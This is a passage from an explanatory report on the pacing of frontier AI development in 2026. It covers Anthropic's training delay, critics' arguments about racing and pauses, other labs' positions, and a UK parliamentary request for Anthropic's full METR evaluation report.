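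He acknowledges the strategy's main difficulty, which is that it works best for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic can influence the others from second place, it doesn't need to race so hard for first. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's idea of "the top" badly inadequate, in which case drawing competitors towards it isn't worth the extra speed.

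Some evidence supports the strategy. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. Other companies can also influence Anthropic. OpenAI tightened its practices in August, when Anthropic was saying that it needed no pause, and disclosed a training pause before Anthropic did.

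Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead, and a year's delay alone would put it well behind them. But if all the American companies waited together, they could take several months without falling behind China. The danger from authoritarian states is therefore a good argument against a very long American pause, but not against a short joint delay. The main obstacle to a short delay is domestic competition, which a federal law could remove.

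Anthropic has also shown that it can afford some delay on its own. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the restrictions. One day's trading in a newly listed stock can reflect many things, but investors evidently did not see the announcement as a disaster. The rise doesn't show how they would react to a year's delay or to Anthropic losing the lead.

Lifland questions a different part of the reply, where Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small" and, in Lifland's reading, implies that a slowdown within the United States would be enough. Lifland thinks developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, far longer than the American lead, so any adequate slowdown has to include China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then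 try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. Pacing might suffice if a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, but occasional six-week delays will not matter if alignment takes a decade.

### Christiano, rival laboratories and governments

Paul Christiano's proposed pause in work on better algorithms would stop the smaller-scale research that Anthropic continued, since that research improves algorithms. Anthropic was using its training delay partly to strengthen its security, which was one of his concerns, but it had not adopted the pause he proposed.

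Other laboratories have supported slowing down in general terms. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies backed the call in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in August that his company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment. Yet on 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. None of these companies was responding to Anthropic's threshold, and supporting a slowdown commits a company to little until somebody sets a limit.

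The Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though the White House accord and a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents went somewhat further. Democrats won the House in November, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. The subpoena Kelsey Piper proposed would let Congress see the evidence that the company removed from METR's report.

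Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested the complete report on 27 November. White refused on Anthropic's behalf in the letter of 4 December, again saying that the missing details could help other developers, but added that the company was still weighing that risk against the difficulty of verifying METR's work.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". His new request largely answers the company's objection, because a committee can read the report in private without giving it to competitors. The report could still leak, and Anthropic may fear that sharing it once will lead other legislatures to ask for it. But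 Anthropic had already trusted METR with the material, so it would have to explain why elected representatives could not see it on similar terms. Byrne's letter has no legal force, unlike a congressional subpoena.
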